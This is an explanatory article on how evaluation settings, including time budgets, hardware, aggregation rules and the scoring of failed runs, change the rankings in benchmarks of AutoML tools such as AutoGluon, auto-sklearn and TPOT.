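# How evaluation settings change comparisons of automated machine-learning tools

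## What a comparison of AutoML tools measures

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to build predictive models from data without a person choosing each step. Much of the field deals with tables in which each row is a case (a patient, a loan, a truck), each column is a measurement, and one column, the target, holds what the user wants to predict. Predicting a category is called classification, and predicting a number is called regression. A data scientist working by hand fills in missing values, turns categories into numbers, picks a learning algorithm and sets its hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The chain of steps from raw table to predictions is called a pipeline. An AutoML tool tries out pipelines and often combines several of the models into an ensemble.

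Dozens of AutoML tools exist, and their developers and outside researchers rank them in benchmarks. Which tool ranks first can depend on the evaluation settings, meaning everything the experimenter fixes in advance: how long each tool may run, on what hardware, on which datasets, and how the scores determine the ranking.

### From a table to predictions

Users have very little to do with a tool such as AutoGluon, Amazon's open-source AutoML software, which needs only three lines of code (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020, *AutoGluon-Tabular*). One line loads the software, one specifies the training file and the target column, and one generates predictions for a second file. Before predicting, the tool identifies the task as classification or regression, sorts the columns into numbers, categories, dates and text, converts each type into a form that models can use, trains a set of models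 and combines them.

A model can memorise the rows it trains on, so a high score on those rows is weak evidence that it will do well on new cases. An AutoML tool therefore holds back some rows as validation data and uses them to compare pipelines. Many tools use cross-validation, which splits the training data into K parts, trains the pipeline K times with a different part left out each time, and averages the K scores on the left-out parts.

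A tool that tries three hundred pipelines and keeps the one with the best validation score has selected partly for luck, so that score overstates how well the pipeline performs. A benchmark therefore keeps a third portion of the data, the test data, whose answers the tool never sees, and uses it to score only the final predictions. *FLAML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes validation error as a proxy for the error that matters. The tool still relies on validation error while it runs because it has no better measure available.

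### The formal problem

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, gave the task a formal statement and a name: combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. Suppose the tool has algorithms $A^{(1)}, \ldots, A^{(m)}$, and algorithm $A^{(j)}$ has a space $\Lambda^{(j)}$ of possible hyperparameter values. The tool looks for

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_\lambda, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

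where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (for example the share of wrong answers) that the algorithm makes on validation part $i$ after training on the rest. In words: of all the algorithms and all their settings, find the combination with the lowest average validation loss. The choice of algorithm can itself count as one more hyperparameter at the top of a tree, because the depth of a decision tree means nothing unless the tool has picked a decision tree. Auto-WEKA's version of this search space covered 39 classification algorithms.

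Nobody can search a space like that to the end, so the practical problem has a clock in it. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020), in *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*, add the constraint

$$\sum_i t_{\lambda_i} < T$$

where $t_{\lambda_i}$ is the time needed to evaluate the i-th pipeline and $T$ is the time budget. This small addition changes what a score means. The tool returns the best pipeline it happened to reach before time ran out, which may be far from the best one in the space. A faster machine shortens every $t_{\lambda_i}$ and lets the tool try more. The score on a dataset therefore belongs jointly to the tool, the budget and the hardware.

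Feurer and colleagues also define the ultimate goal of a tool's developers as low expected error over a distribution of datasets. That expectation can't be computed either, so it has to be approximated by an average over a finite collection of datasets, such as a benchmark. No formula can determine how well a benchmark resembles the tables that real users bring.

### How the tools search

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the loss depends on the pipeline, uses it to pick the most promising pipeline to try next, and updates the model with the result. Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn both work this way, and auto-sklearn also starts its search from pipelines that did well on earlier datasets. TPOT uses evolutionary search. *Evaluation of a Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool for Automating Data Science* (2016) describes how the program inserts, removes and modifies pipeline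 steps to improve accuracy. H2O AutoML combines preset configurations with random search, which draws hyperparameter values by chance, and its developers decide beforehand how much time each algorithm gets. FLAML, from Microsoft, starts with quick trials on simple models and small samples and moves to longer ones as the search goes on.

AutoGluon trains a fixed portfolio of models in a preset order, mostly without a search, and stacks them. Models in a second layer receive the original columns plus the first layer's predictions, and a weighted combination of the second layer's outputs gives the final prediction. The approach is still in use. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) applied AutoGluon to data from Scania trucks.

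AutoML tools differ in much more than their search strategy, and a benchmark compares whole tools. If auto-sklearn beats TPOT, the cause could be Bayesian optimisation, the ensemble that auto-sklearn builds at the end, or the way each program spreads work over processors. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) list this in *AMLB* as perhaps the biggest limitation of their benchmark.

### From a table of scores to a ranking

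A benchmark runs every tool on every dataset under stated settings and records the scores in a table with a row per tool and a column per dataset. Each cell is usually an average over several splits of the data or several repeated runs. To rank the tools, the experimenter has to reduce each row to one number.

The mean score is the plain average of a row. The win count is the number of datasets on which a tool comes out ahead. For the mean rank, the experimenter orders the tools on each dataset, gives the best one rank 1, and averages each tool's ranks over all datasets. A scaled score first puts the datasets on a common footing:

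$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $s$ is the tool's score on a dataset, $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference model and $s_{\text{best}}$ is the best score that any tool reached. Gijsbers and colleagues use a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, as the reference, so 0 means the tool matched the random forest and 1 means it reached the best score.

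A made-up example with two tools and three datasets is enough to set these measures against one another.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean score | Wins | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Tool B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1 | 1.67 |

Tool A scores higher than Tool B on two of three datasets and has the better mean rank, but Tool B has a much higher mean score. Someone who wants the tool more likely to come first on similar datasets would choose A, while someone who wants to avoid a very poor result would choose B.

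Either tool can have the higher average scaled score, depending on how well the random forest does. If the random forest scores 0.85 on the first two datasets and 0.40 on the third, tool A averages 0.75 and tool B averages 0.87. If the random forest instead scores 0.88 on the first two datasets, B's average drops to 0.67 while A's stays at 0.75, even though neither tool has changed.

A tool's mean rank depends on which other tools are in the comparison, so the list of competitors is also an evaluation setting. If two mediocre tools that score 0.70 on every dataset are added, they finish behind both A and B on the first two datasets but ahead of A on the third, where A falls to fourth place. A's mean rank worsens to 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

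Such disagreements are common in real data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) launched a public leaderboard for models of tabular data, and *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared the leaderboard's top 20 models in pairs, separately for three types of task. In 38% of the pairs for two-class problems, 42% for problems with more classes and 47% for regression, the model with the better mean score won no more than 60% of the datasets. These figures overstate outright contradictions, because some of those models still won more than half the datasets. The regression figure needs extra care because errors are measured in the target's units, so a dataset of house prices can outweigh one of delivery times in a plain mean.

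TabArena's own table, which compares about forty model configurations on 51 datasets, has a starker case. RealMLP, a tuned and ensembled neural network, had the best mean rank, 8.5, but won on only one dataset. TabPFNv2, a pretrained model that was also tuned and ensembled, won on 11, more than any other entry, but had a mean rank of only 14.9. A scoring rule partly explains this difference. TabPFNv2 accepts only small tables and could run on 33 of the datasets, so TabArena filled in the results of an untuned random forest for the other 18.

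### The designs of AutoMLBench and AMLB

Two large studies document their settings closely enough for others to examine what those settings do. Their names are confusingly alike.

*AutoMLBench* (Eldeeb, Maher and colleagues, 2022) compares six tools: Auto-WEKA, auto-sklearn, TPOT, Recipe, ATM and SmartML. It includes four versions of auto-sklearn, with the warm start and the ensemble each switched on or off, and two versions of SmartML, which makes ten competitors plus a random forest baseline. The 100 datasets are all classification tasks, half with two classes and half with more. Each tool trained on 70% of a dataset and predicted the other 30%, and the reported score is the average F1 over ten trials. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags.) The time budgets were 10, 30, 60 and 240 minutes, and the experimenters stopped any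 run that exceeded its budget by more than 10%. Each machine had 2 virtual CPUs and 7.5 GB of memory. When counting wins, Eldeeb and colleagues treat any difference below 1% as a tie, so if tool B in the example had scored 0.895 on the first two datasets, A's two wins would have become ties.

AMLB, the AutoML Benchmark, covers nine tools: AutoGluon, auto-sklearn, auto-sklearn 2, FLAML, GAMA, H2O AutoML, LightAutoML, MLJAR and TPOT. It has 71 classification and 33 regression tasks, budgets of 1 and 4 hours, and machines with 8 virtual CPUs and 32 GB of memory. In place of a single split it uses ten folds, so every row of a dataset serves once as test data. The metric varies with the task:

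- For two classes it is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.
- For more classes it is log loss, which punishes confident wrong answers.
- For regression it is root-mean-squared error.

Gijsbers and colleagues published the final version in 2024. Most of its results come from the tools as they stood in June 2023, and some date from September 2021. Newer releases may well rank differently.

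The tools' developers helped to connect their software to AMLB and chose the mode it ran in. This guards against a rival misconfiguring a tool, but it also means that people with a stake in the results helped to set up the benchmark. Two of AMLB's authors worked at H2O.ai, which makes H2O AutoML, and two others wrote GAMA. The AMLB paper stresses that its results do not show which tool is ultimately the best. AMLB has nonetheless become the standard benchmark, and *Winning by Peeking* (2026) still calls it the reference protocol.

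Only auto-sklearn and TPOT appear in the rankings of both studies, so one study's results can rarely confirm or contradict the other's directly. A one-hour limit also allows different amounts of processor time in each. AMLB's shortest budget, one hour on 8 virtual CPUs, provides as much processor time as AutoMLBench's longest, four hours on 2, at least for a tool that keeps all its processors busy.

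### What can change when a setting changes

Repeating a comparison of two AutoML tools with a longer time budget or other datasets can change which tool leads, whether the lead is statistically significant, or how large it is. Suppose tool A leads tool B by 0.03 in mean score. If B leads when the comparison is repeated, the result is a reversal. If A still leads, the result of a significance test, which assesses whether the lead could plausibly be due to chance, may change. For example, a lead of 0.03 might be significant on 100 datasets but not on 30. This field mostly uses the tests that Demšar (2006) recommended in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. The order and the test result may also both stay the same while the lead shrinks to 0.01.

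Papers tend to report all three changes as "the results depend on the setting", but they call for different responses. If the ranking reverses, a user who goes by the mean score should pick the other tool. If the difference is no longer statistically significant, A is still the better guess, but on weaker evidence. A smaller gap matters mainly to someone weighing A's lead against the resources it uses, for instance if A needs four times the computing time to score 0.01 higher.

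## How the time budget changes the ranking

A tool's error on a dataset usually falls as the time budget grows, quickly at first and then slowly. A benchmark with one or two budgets shows only one or two points on this curve of error against time. If two tools' curves cross, their ranking depends on whether the budget falls before or after the crossing.

### Why performance curves cross

Suppose two tools have these errors on a dataset, with the budget $t$ in minutes:

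$$e_A = 0.100 - 0.002\,\log_2(t/10), \qquad e_B = 0.120 - 0.007\,\log_2(t/10)$$

Tool A starts out better, but each doubling of the time lowers its error by only 0.002, against 0.007 for tool B.

| Budget (minutes) | Error of A | Error of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.120 | A |
| 60 | 0.095 | 0.102 | A |
| 160 | 0.092 | 0.092 | tie |
| 240 | 0.091 | 0.088 | B |

The curves cross where $0.005\,\log_2(t/10) = 0.020$, which gives 160 minutes. A therefore ranks first in a one-hour benchmark and B ranks first in a four-hour benchmark, and both rankings are correct for their time budgets. Faster hardware makes the curves cross earlier, after 80 minutes on a machine that runs everything twice as fast.

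AutoML tools differ in how well they perform at first and how quickly they improve, for several reasons. One is start-up time, because a tool has to load its software, inspect the data and train at least one model before it can return anything. FLAML keeps this phase short by trying models that train quickly first. Evolutionary tools such as TPOT and GAMA take much longer because they have to score a whole population of starting pipelines before they can breed better ones from the best. With 100 pipelines that each take six seconds to score, evolution begins after ten minutes. Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers (2025), in *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping*, point out that an evolutionary tool that runs out of time at this stage has in effect done a random search.

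A tool with a good portfolio, a list of models prepared in advance, does well almost immediately. AutoGluon has one, and auto-sklearn's warm start works in a similar way. Eldeeb and colleagues compared auto-sklearn with and without the warm start, with the ensemble off in both cases. At 10 minutes, the warm-started version was better by more than 1% on 28 datasets and worse on 12. At 240 minutes, it was better on 14 and worse on 20. The ranking by number of datasets won therefore reversed, although the warm-started version still had the higher mean F1 at 240 minutes (0.873 against 0.867).

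A tool's search space determines where its error curve flattens out. By default, ATM considers only decision trees, nearest neighbours and logistic regression, so it can't return a boosted ensemble of trees however long it runs. A tool with a larger search space may improve more slowly at first but still reach a lower error.

### What extra time did in AutoMLBench

Eldeeb and colleagues also compared each tool's results across their four time budgets. They counted a dataset as gaining or losing when its F1 changed by more than one percentage point. When the full version of auto-sklearn went from 60 to 240 minutes, 22 datasets gained, 63 stayed level and 14 lost. The gains averaged 4.8 points and the losses 3.2, so quadrupling the time raised F1 by an average of 0.6 points per dataset.

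| From 60 to 240 minutes | Gained | Level | Lost | Mean change in F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto-sklearn, full | 22 | 63 | 14 | +0.006 | 0.129 |
| auto-sklearn, no warm start or ensemble | 22 | 63 | 13 | −0.003 | 0.099 |
| Auto-WEKA | 17 | 61 | 8 | +0.005 | 0.042 |
| TPOT | 18 | 47 | 5 | +0.004 | 0.008 |
| ATM | 21 | 39 | 17 | +0.008 | 0.394 |
| SmartML with ensemble | 23 | 53 | 19 | +0.008 | 0.305 |
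| Recipe | 4 | 69 | 2 | +0.002 | 0.345 |

The counts add up to less than 100 because some runs failed. Across all ten configurations, 21% of the comparisons between 60 and 240 minutes were gains, 65% were level and 14% were losses.

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the change and checks whether the rises outrank the falls by more than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally called significant. TPOT has the clearest result in the table, despite one of the smallest mean changes, because its score rarely fell. The stripped-down auto-sklearn's F1 rose on more datasets than it fell, but its mean F1 dropped because the falls averaged 8.7 points and the rises only 3.6.

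Larger increases in the time budget helped more. From 10 to 240 minutes, full auto-sklearn gained 0.016, with a p-value of 0.004. Eldeeb and colleagues ran 60 tests comparing pairs of budgets, and 19 gave p-values below 0.05, all for Auto-WEKA, TPOT and three of the four versions of auto-sklearn. About three would fall below 0.05 by chance if time made no difference. ATM, Recipe and both versions of SmartML had no clearly significant gain between any two budgets.

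Freitas, Lavado and Bernardino ran Auto-WEKA for 5, 15 and 30 minutes on small datasets and found no significant improvement from the extra time. In a later, larger study, Eldeeb and colleagues found a significant improvement between 10 and 30 minutes (p = 0.016), but the average gain was only 0.008, which is easy to miss in a smaller study.

These tests show that the tools' scores change at different rates as the time budget grows, which is necessary for the ranking to change, but none of the tests compares one tool with another. TPOT rises the most, though more because it finishes more runs than because it finds better pipelines. Its mean F1 on the datasets it completed was 0.890 at 10 minutes and 0.888 at 240 minutes.

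Eldeeb and colleagues tested whether 4 hours was long enough by running nine of the configurations for 4 and 8 hours on 14 randomly chosen datasets. They concluded that the difference did not necessarily favour 8 hours and was not statistically significant, so they dropped the longer budget. However, the p-value for auto-sklearn with only the ensemble switched on is 0.039, below the threshold used in the rest of the study. If the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would fall below that threshold by chance more than a third of the time. More surprisingly, if the differences are 8 hours minus 4, as the table's wording suggests, eight of the nine configurations scored lower with the extra time, including TPOT, which dropped by 0.050. Fourteen datasets are too few to settle whether that decline is real.

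### How a longer search can lower the test score

Because a tool chooses by validation score, every additional pipeline is another chance for a mediocre one to win by luck.

Suppose a tool has already found a pipeline with a true accuracy of 0.90 and a validation accuracy of 0.90. It spends its remaining time on pipelines with a true accuracy of 0.88, whose validation scores vary around 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each of them has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 0.90. The chance that at least one will replace the better pipeline is 37% after 20 such pipelines and 99% after 200. If that happens, the test score falls by 0.02 even though the validation score has risen. Eldeeb and colleagues suggest this kind of over-fitting as a possible reason why SmartML and Auto-WEKA did worse on some datasets at 60 minutes than at 30.

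The example exaggerates the danger because it treats the chance errors in the pipelines' scores as independent. A tool scores its pipelines on the same held-out rows, so an easy set of rows raises all their scores. *Winning by Peeking* measured how much apparent accuracy a search gains by picking the luckiest of its candidates. The gain grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points in 60-second searches, about a fifth of what a calculation with independent errors predicts. Searches of several hours try many more pipelines, but the expected luck of the best candidate grows slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ for $K$ candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 60 raises that factor only from 2.45 to 2.86.

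Some of the losses in AutoMLBench are probably due to noise rather than over-fitting. Six of its 100 datasets have fewer than 100 rows. The smallest has 45, which leaves 13 or 14 for testing, so a single changed prediction can move the score by several points. SmartML with its ensemble gained 85 points on one dataset between 10 and 30 minutes and lost 84 on one between 30 and 60. Changes that large don't look like gradual over-fitting. SmartML also had the least stable results when Eldeeb and colleagues ran each tool ten times on one dataset with the same budget.

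### The same ranking from five minutes to an hour

Campero Jurado and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against worrying about the time budget. They ran 11 tools on AMLB's 104 tasks at 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes, partly to reduce the processor time needed. Evaluating one tool at AMLB's usual budgets of 1 and 4 hours takes about 40,000 processor hours. By the same arithmetic, a five-minute version would take about 700.

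The ranking covers eight of the tools and leaves out three that had technical or methodological problems. AutoGluon appears three times: with its best-quality preset, with a high-quality preset that predicts faster, and with that faster preset under a strict limit on prediction time. The correlation between the rankings at different time budgets was above 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement. AutoGluon's best-quality preset came first at every budget.

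Their table gives the mean ranks at 60 minutes and the changes at shorter budgets. Adding the two gives the ranking at five minutes.

| Entry | Mean rank, 60 minutes | Change | Mean rank, 5 minutes | Place, 60 → 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon, best quality | 2.52 | +0.13 | 2.65 | 1 → 1 |
| AutoGluon, high quality | 3.72 | +0.71 | 4.43 | 2 → 2 |
| AutoGluon, limited prediction time | 5.15 | +0.14 | 5.29 | 3 → 4 |
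| LightAutoML | 5.68 | −0.51 | 5.17 | 4 → 3 |
| FLAML | 5.71 | −0.35 | 5.36 | 5 → 5 |
| MLJAR | 6.16 | +0.38 | 6.54 | 6 → 7 |
| H2O AutoML | 6.42 | −0.28 | 6.14 | 7 → 6 |
| auto-sklearn | 6.82 | +0.35 | 7.17 | 8 → 8 |
| GAMA | 7.85 | +1.46 | 9.31 | 9 → 10 |
| TPOT | 9.05 | −0.61 | 8.44 | 10 → 9 |

Three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places when the time budget changes. LightAutoML passes the fastest AutoGluon preset, H2O AutoML passes MLJAR, and TPOT passes GAMA. The other 42 of the 45 possible pairs keep their order.

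A correlation of 0.96 is compatible with such swaps because it depends heavily on the entries at the top and bottom of the ranking. At 60 minutes, AutoGluon's best-quality preset is more than three ranks ahead of LightAutoML, the closest rival tool, and its mean rank changes by at most 0.13 between budgets. In the middle, five tools from LightAutoML to auto-sklearn are within 1.14 ranks of one another, and shifts of 0.3 or 0.5 are common. AutoGluon ranks first at both 5 and 60 minutes, but the order of H2O AutoML and MLJAR changes between those budgets.

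Some of these swaps are better supported than others. H2O AutoML is ahead of MLJAR by 0.25 to 0.48 in mean rank at 5, 10 and 30 minutes, and falls behind only at 60. TPOT is also ahead of GAMA at all three shorter budgets. LightAutoML leads the fast AutoGluon preset only at 5 minutes, by 0.12. The mean ranks are noisy. For example, auto-sklearn's goes from 7.17 at 5 minutes to 8.41 at 10 and then to 6.75 at 30, which is hard to explain by its rivals' steady improvement. Both GAMA and the fast AutoGluon preset had more failed runs at 5 minutes, so failures may partly explain the swaps involving them.

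The ten changes in mean rank at 5 minutes add up to +1.42, a net loss for the tools. The mean ranks in a comparison with the same entries always add up to the same total, so the simple baselines that Campero Jurado and colleagues included must have improved by the same amount. The advantage of using an AutoML tool at all therefore gets somewhat smaller when there is very little time.

AutoGluon's portfolio plausibly explains its steadiness, as Campero Jurado and colleagues note, but there are two reasons for some caution. First, Nick Erickson, the first author of the AutoGluon paper, contributed to the study, and according to its acknowledgements, only Amazon's internal timelines kept him from being listed as a co-author. Second, portfolios are built from results on earlier datasets, many of them public, and Gijsbers and colleagues warn that tools that learn from earlier datasets have probably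 learned from some that are also in the benchmark. Such an overlap would help most when there is little time to search.

### Single datasets and early stopping

An average over 104 tasks hides how the ranking changes on each dataset, which matters to a user who has only one. Campero Jurado and colleagues therefore also correlated the rankings at different time budgets separately for each dataset. Most correlations between the 30-minute and 60-minute rankings were close to 1. Correlations between the 5-minute and 60-minute rankings varied more, and some fell below 0.5 on datasets with more than 1,000 columns.

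Seven tasks had correlations of 0.6 or less in all three comparisons with the 60-minute results. Campero Jurado and colleagues suggest reasons such as class imbalance, missing values and complex relationships between columns. The seven tasks are also small. The largest has 5,124 rows, and three have fewer than 700. Most tools can try many pipelines on tables that small in five minutes, so unfinished searches are unlikely to explain all seven. It seems at least as likely that the tools nearly tied and random variation changed their order. Across the whole benchmark, the number of rows and columns explained little of the ranking stability. The strongest correlation was −0.24, for the number of columns in classification tasks.

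The study also looked at early stopping, in which a tool quits before its budget runs out if it has stopped improving. Five tools offered it, with varying rules. TPOT, for example, stopped after three generations without progress. Early stopping saved time on 89% of tasks for AutoGluon's preset with limited prediction time, but on only 36% for H2O AutoML. Typical runs of FLAML and H2O AutoML saved at most 25 seconds, while some runs of TPOT saved more than 1,000 seconds.

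The effect of early stopping on accuracy depended on the tool. AutoGluon's scores mostly stayed about the same, while TPOT's rose substantially in some cases and fell substantially in others. Campero Jurado and colleagues write that early stopping often improved the models, which would make sense if it sometimes prevented over-fitting. But they found no statistically significant average improvement (p = 0.145 for regression, 0.115 for two-class problems and 0.586 for problems with more classes). Larger datasets did not benefit more overall. Early stopping also complicates benchmarking, because a 60-minute ranking may compare a tool that ran for 60 minutes with one that stopped after 10.

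### One hour against four

Gijsbers and colleagues wanted to record each tool's full performance curve over time, but many tools don't support that. As a rough substitute, AMLB compares results at two time budgets, 1 hour and 4 hours.

Giving the tools four times as much time made little difference. Scores generally improved slightly, and in almost every combination of task type and budget, AutoGluon's best-quality preset had the best mean rank and TPOT had the worst. The other tools were close together, and their order changed only slightly. Campero Jurado and colleagues computed rank correlations for each dataset from AMLB's published results. Most were around 0.9 or higher, and few were below 0.7.

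Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the other tools' curves are flat because their search spaces limit them. They reject the explanation that these tools had already found the best possible models, because AutoGluon scored better on the same data. If the best result on a dataset requires stacking, a tool that doesn't stack won't reach it however long it runs. Results from TabArena also suggest that what a tool does with its trained models matters a great deal. Erickson and colleagues found that without combining several configurations of each model into an ensemble, the top three individual models on their first leaderboard would all have ranked below the fourth, CatBoost.

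Tools exceeded the memory and time limits more often with a 4-hour budget than with a 1-hour budget, possibly because they keep saving more models or build larger pipelines as they run.

AMLB and the shorter-budget study agree on most points, and AutoMLBench conflicts with them less than it first appears to. Performance stayed level on about two thirds of its datasets between 60 and 240 minutes. AutoMLBench also used smaller machines, so for a tool that uses every processor, 10 minutes there equal about two and a half on an AMLB machine. Performance improves faster with added time at that budget than at any budget Campero Jurado and colleagues tested.

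### Budgets of a minute or less

With time budgets under five minutes, a large ensemble could lose its advantage because there may be no time to build one. *Winning by Peeking* compared FLAML and AutoGluon at 60 seconds with Orcetra, a small tool by the paper's authors that fits a fixed set of standard models and then searches at random. After the authors corrected errors in their first comparison, Orcetra won 34.3% of 143 datasets, FLAML 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%, with 10.5% ties. Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost to it on 62, and beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost to it on 62. Neither difference is statistically significant.

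AutoGluon had a clear lead at 5 minutes and none at 60 seconds, but the studies differed in more than their time budgets. The 60-second comparison used AutoGluon's medium-quality preset without one of its neural networks, and a single split of each dataset. Showing where the lead begins would require one study that ran the same preset on the same tasks at 1 and 5 minutes.

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have changed what tools can achieve in a short time budget. Developers train these neural networks in advance, mostly on artificial tables. Given a new dataset, the model takes the training rows as input and predicts the test rows in one pass, without searching for a pipeline.

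In February 2026 these models were still slightly behind a long AutoML run. On TabArena's two-class problems, *TabICLv2* (2026) reports a mean rank of 4.43 for its untuned model and 3.83 for AutoGluon 1.5 with four hours. The gap was wider on problems with more classes, at 6.75 against 4.00. By May the gap had closed. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports an Elo rating, TabArena's main measure, of 1638 for its default model and 1641 for four-hour AutoGluon 1.5. A 100-point Elo lead means an expected win rate of about 64%, and this 3-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either rating. TabPFN-3 needed 5 seconds of training per 1,000 rows, compared with 347 for AutoGluon.

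By 2026, some fast models were rated above slower tools. *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1785 for TabFM, Google's foundation model, and 1668 for AutoGluon 1.5 with a four-hour budget. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from the company Prior Labs, reports that its main model rated 130 points above AutoGluon 1.6 in a fifth of the time. One of the three TabPFN-3.5 variants has the highest rating at every time budget in that comparison, which covers 51 datasets. All of these figures come from the developers of the winning models.

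AutoGluon has adopted the same models, so the comparison isn't simply between searching and not searching. Its new "extreme" preset, which includes several foundation models, does better in 5 minutes than the older best-quality preset does in 4 hours, according to the *Version 1.4.0* release notes. In the version 1.6 notes, the latest extreme preset has an 84% win rate against the four-hour best-quality preset and trains 65 times as fast. The speed depends partly on hardware, since the extreme preset is meant for machines with a graphics processor. In version 1.4, it used its new portfolio only on datasets of up to 30,000 rows.

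Large tables remain harder for the fast models. On BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with more varied data, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5 on datasets with more than 100,000 rows. They also lead when the test cases come from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. That lead disappears when the largest tables are excluded.

Fu and colleagues left TabFM unchanged and had an AI agent spend up to six hours per dataset rewriting the data preparation around it, for example by adding columns based on known physical formulas. The best version raised TabFM's rating from 1785 to 2013. This gain may be somewhat overstated, because the agent searched on the training data of one split and the resulting pipeline was then scored on other splits, whose test rows overlap with that training data. Still, the 228-point gain suggests that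 TabFM, like the older tools in AMLB, plateaued partly because of limits on what it was allowed to try.

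## How failed runs are scored

TPOT completed about 43 of AutoMLBench's 100 datasets in 10 minutes and about 89 in 240 minutes, but its mean F1 on the completed datasets barely changed. Whether the extra time helped TPOT therefore depends on how a benchmark scores a run that returns no model.

### Why tools return no model

Gijsbers and colleagues sorted the failures in AMLB into four types:

- Memory errors happen when a tool needs more memory than the machine has, or tries to use memory it has no access to.
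- Time errors are runs that exceed the budget by more than an hour.
- Data errors come from unusual properties of a dataset, such as a very rare class.
- Implementation errors are bugs in the tool.

They call these failure types crude because one could describe every failure as a bug. Memory and time limits were the main cause of failure for most tools, and failures clustered on the largest datasets.

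A rare class can make a tool fail even on a small table. Two of AMLB's datasets, yeast (1,484 rows) and wine-quality-white (4,898 rows), each have a class with only five cases. When one of the five is in the test data, four remain for training. If a tool then splits the training data into five parts for its own cross-validation, at least one part lacks the class. GAMA, LightAutoML and TPOT failed on exactly the folds that left four cases for training, probably for this reason.

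Other failures had little to do with the data. MLJAR's most accurate mode had 284 implementation errors, more than twice as many as the next tool, and 256 of them were variations of three errors. The step that combines models probably caused these, since MLJAR's faster mode skips it and had none of the three. With a one-hour budget, the accurate mode returned no results on any fold of credit-g, a table of only 1,000 rows.

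Giving tools more time reduced the total number of failures in AMLB. Memory and time errors became more common, but implementation errors fell by more. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that some tools, to meet the one-hour limit, ended their search before they had a model ready to make predictions.

### What happens when a benchmark ignores failures

The simplest rule is to average over the runs that finished. A tool that crashes on hard datasets is then scored only on the easier ones.

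*What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recomputed a small set of AMLB results for five tools on three datasets, with ten folds per dataset. Of the 150 results, one was missing, a fold for auto-sklearn. Auto-sklearn's mean AUC over its other 29 folds is 0.830. But the missing fold is from its hardest dataset by far, on which it averages about 0.61, compared with 0.93 on the other two. Giving the three datasets equal weight lowers its mean to 0.822, and scoring the missing fold as a random guess (0.5) lowers it to 0.819. Auto-sklearn ranks second under all three methods, so the scoring rule makes little difference when only one result in 150 is missing.

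Truong, Walters and colleagues (2019) saw many more failures in *Towards Automated Machine Learning*, where they gave six tools 15 minutes on each of nearly 300 datasets. They chose that limit so that every tool would finish at least 70% of the datasets, but some tools finished fewer. The tools included Auto-keras and Ludwig, which build neural networks, and Darwin, a commercial product.

| Runs unfinished after 15 minutes | Two classes | More classes | Regression |
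|---|---|---|---|
| H2O AutoML | 8% | 21% | 11% |
| Auto-keras | not given | 2% | 4% |
| Ludwig | 4% | 24% | 24% |
| TPOT | 13% | 35% | 25% |
| auto-sklearn | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Darwin | 26% | 51% | 56% |

Truong and colleagues concluded that Auto-keras and auto-sklearn were slightly ahead on problems with more than two classes, and that H2O AutoML and Darwin were slightly ahead on two-class problems. Gijsbers and colleagues consider such comparisons impossible to interpret. They argue that the datasets on which a tool returns nothing are probably the hard ones, so a tool could look better simply because it failed on them.

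That is an assumption, but some of Truong and colleagues' results support it. In a follow-up with time budgets of up to three hours, only two of seven tools returned any result on two regression datasets with roughly 21,000 and 62,000 columns.

The criticism affects some conclusions more than others. H2O AutoML's good result on two-class problems is based on 92% of the datasets, while Darwin's is based on 74%. On problems with more classes, Auto-keras finished 98% of its runs and auto-sklearn finished 70%. If a failure counted as zero accuracy, auto-sklearn's accuracy on finished runs would have to be 1.4 times Auto-keras's for the two to tie. Truong and colleagues printed the failure rates under their plots, so readers can make this correction.

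A benchmark could instead drop every dataset on which any tool failed. All tools would then be compared on the same data, but the benchmark would lose the hard datasets, and one unreliable tool could eliminate most of the datasets. In AutoMLBench, Recipe completed only about 33 of the 100 datasets with a 10-minute limit, so at most that many would remain. Erickson and colleagues avoid some foreseeable failures in TabArena by running each model only on datasets within its stated limits, but they still have to fill in the missing results, as with TabPFNv2.

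### A reversal that depends on the scoring rule

If five or more of a tool's ten trials on a dataset failed, Eldeeb and colleagues gave the tool a score of 0 and counted the dataset as a failure. They then reported two averages for each tool: the plain mean over the datasets it completed, and a mean weighted by its success rate,

$$\text{Mean}_{succ} = \text{Mean} \times \frac{N}{T}$$

where $N$ is the number of successful runs and $T$ the total number of runs. The plain mean is the sum of the successful scores divided by $N$, so multiplying by $N/T$ gives the same sum divided by $T$. Weighting by the success rate is therefore the same as scoring every failure as zero.

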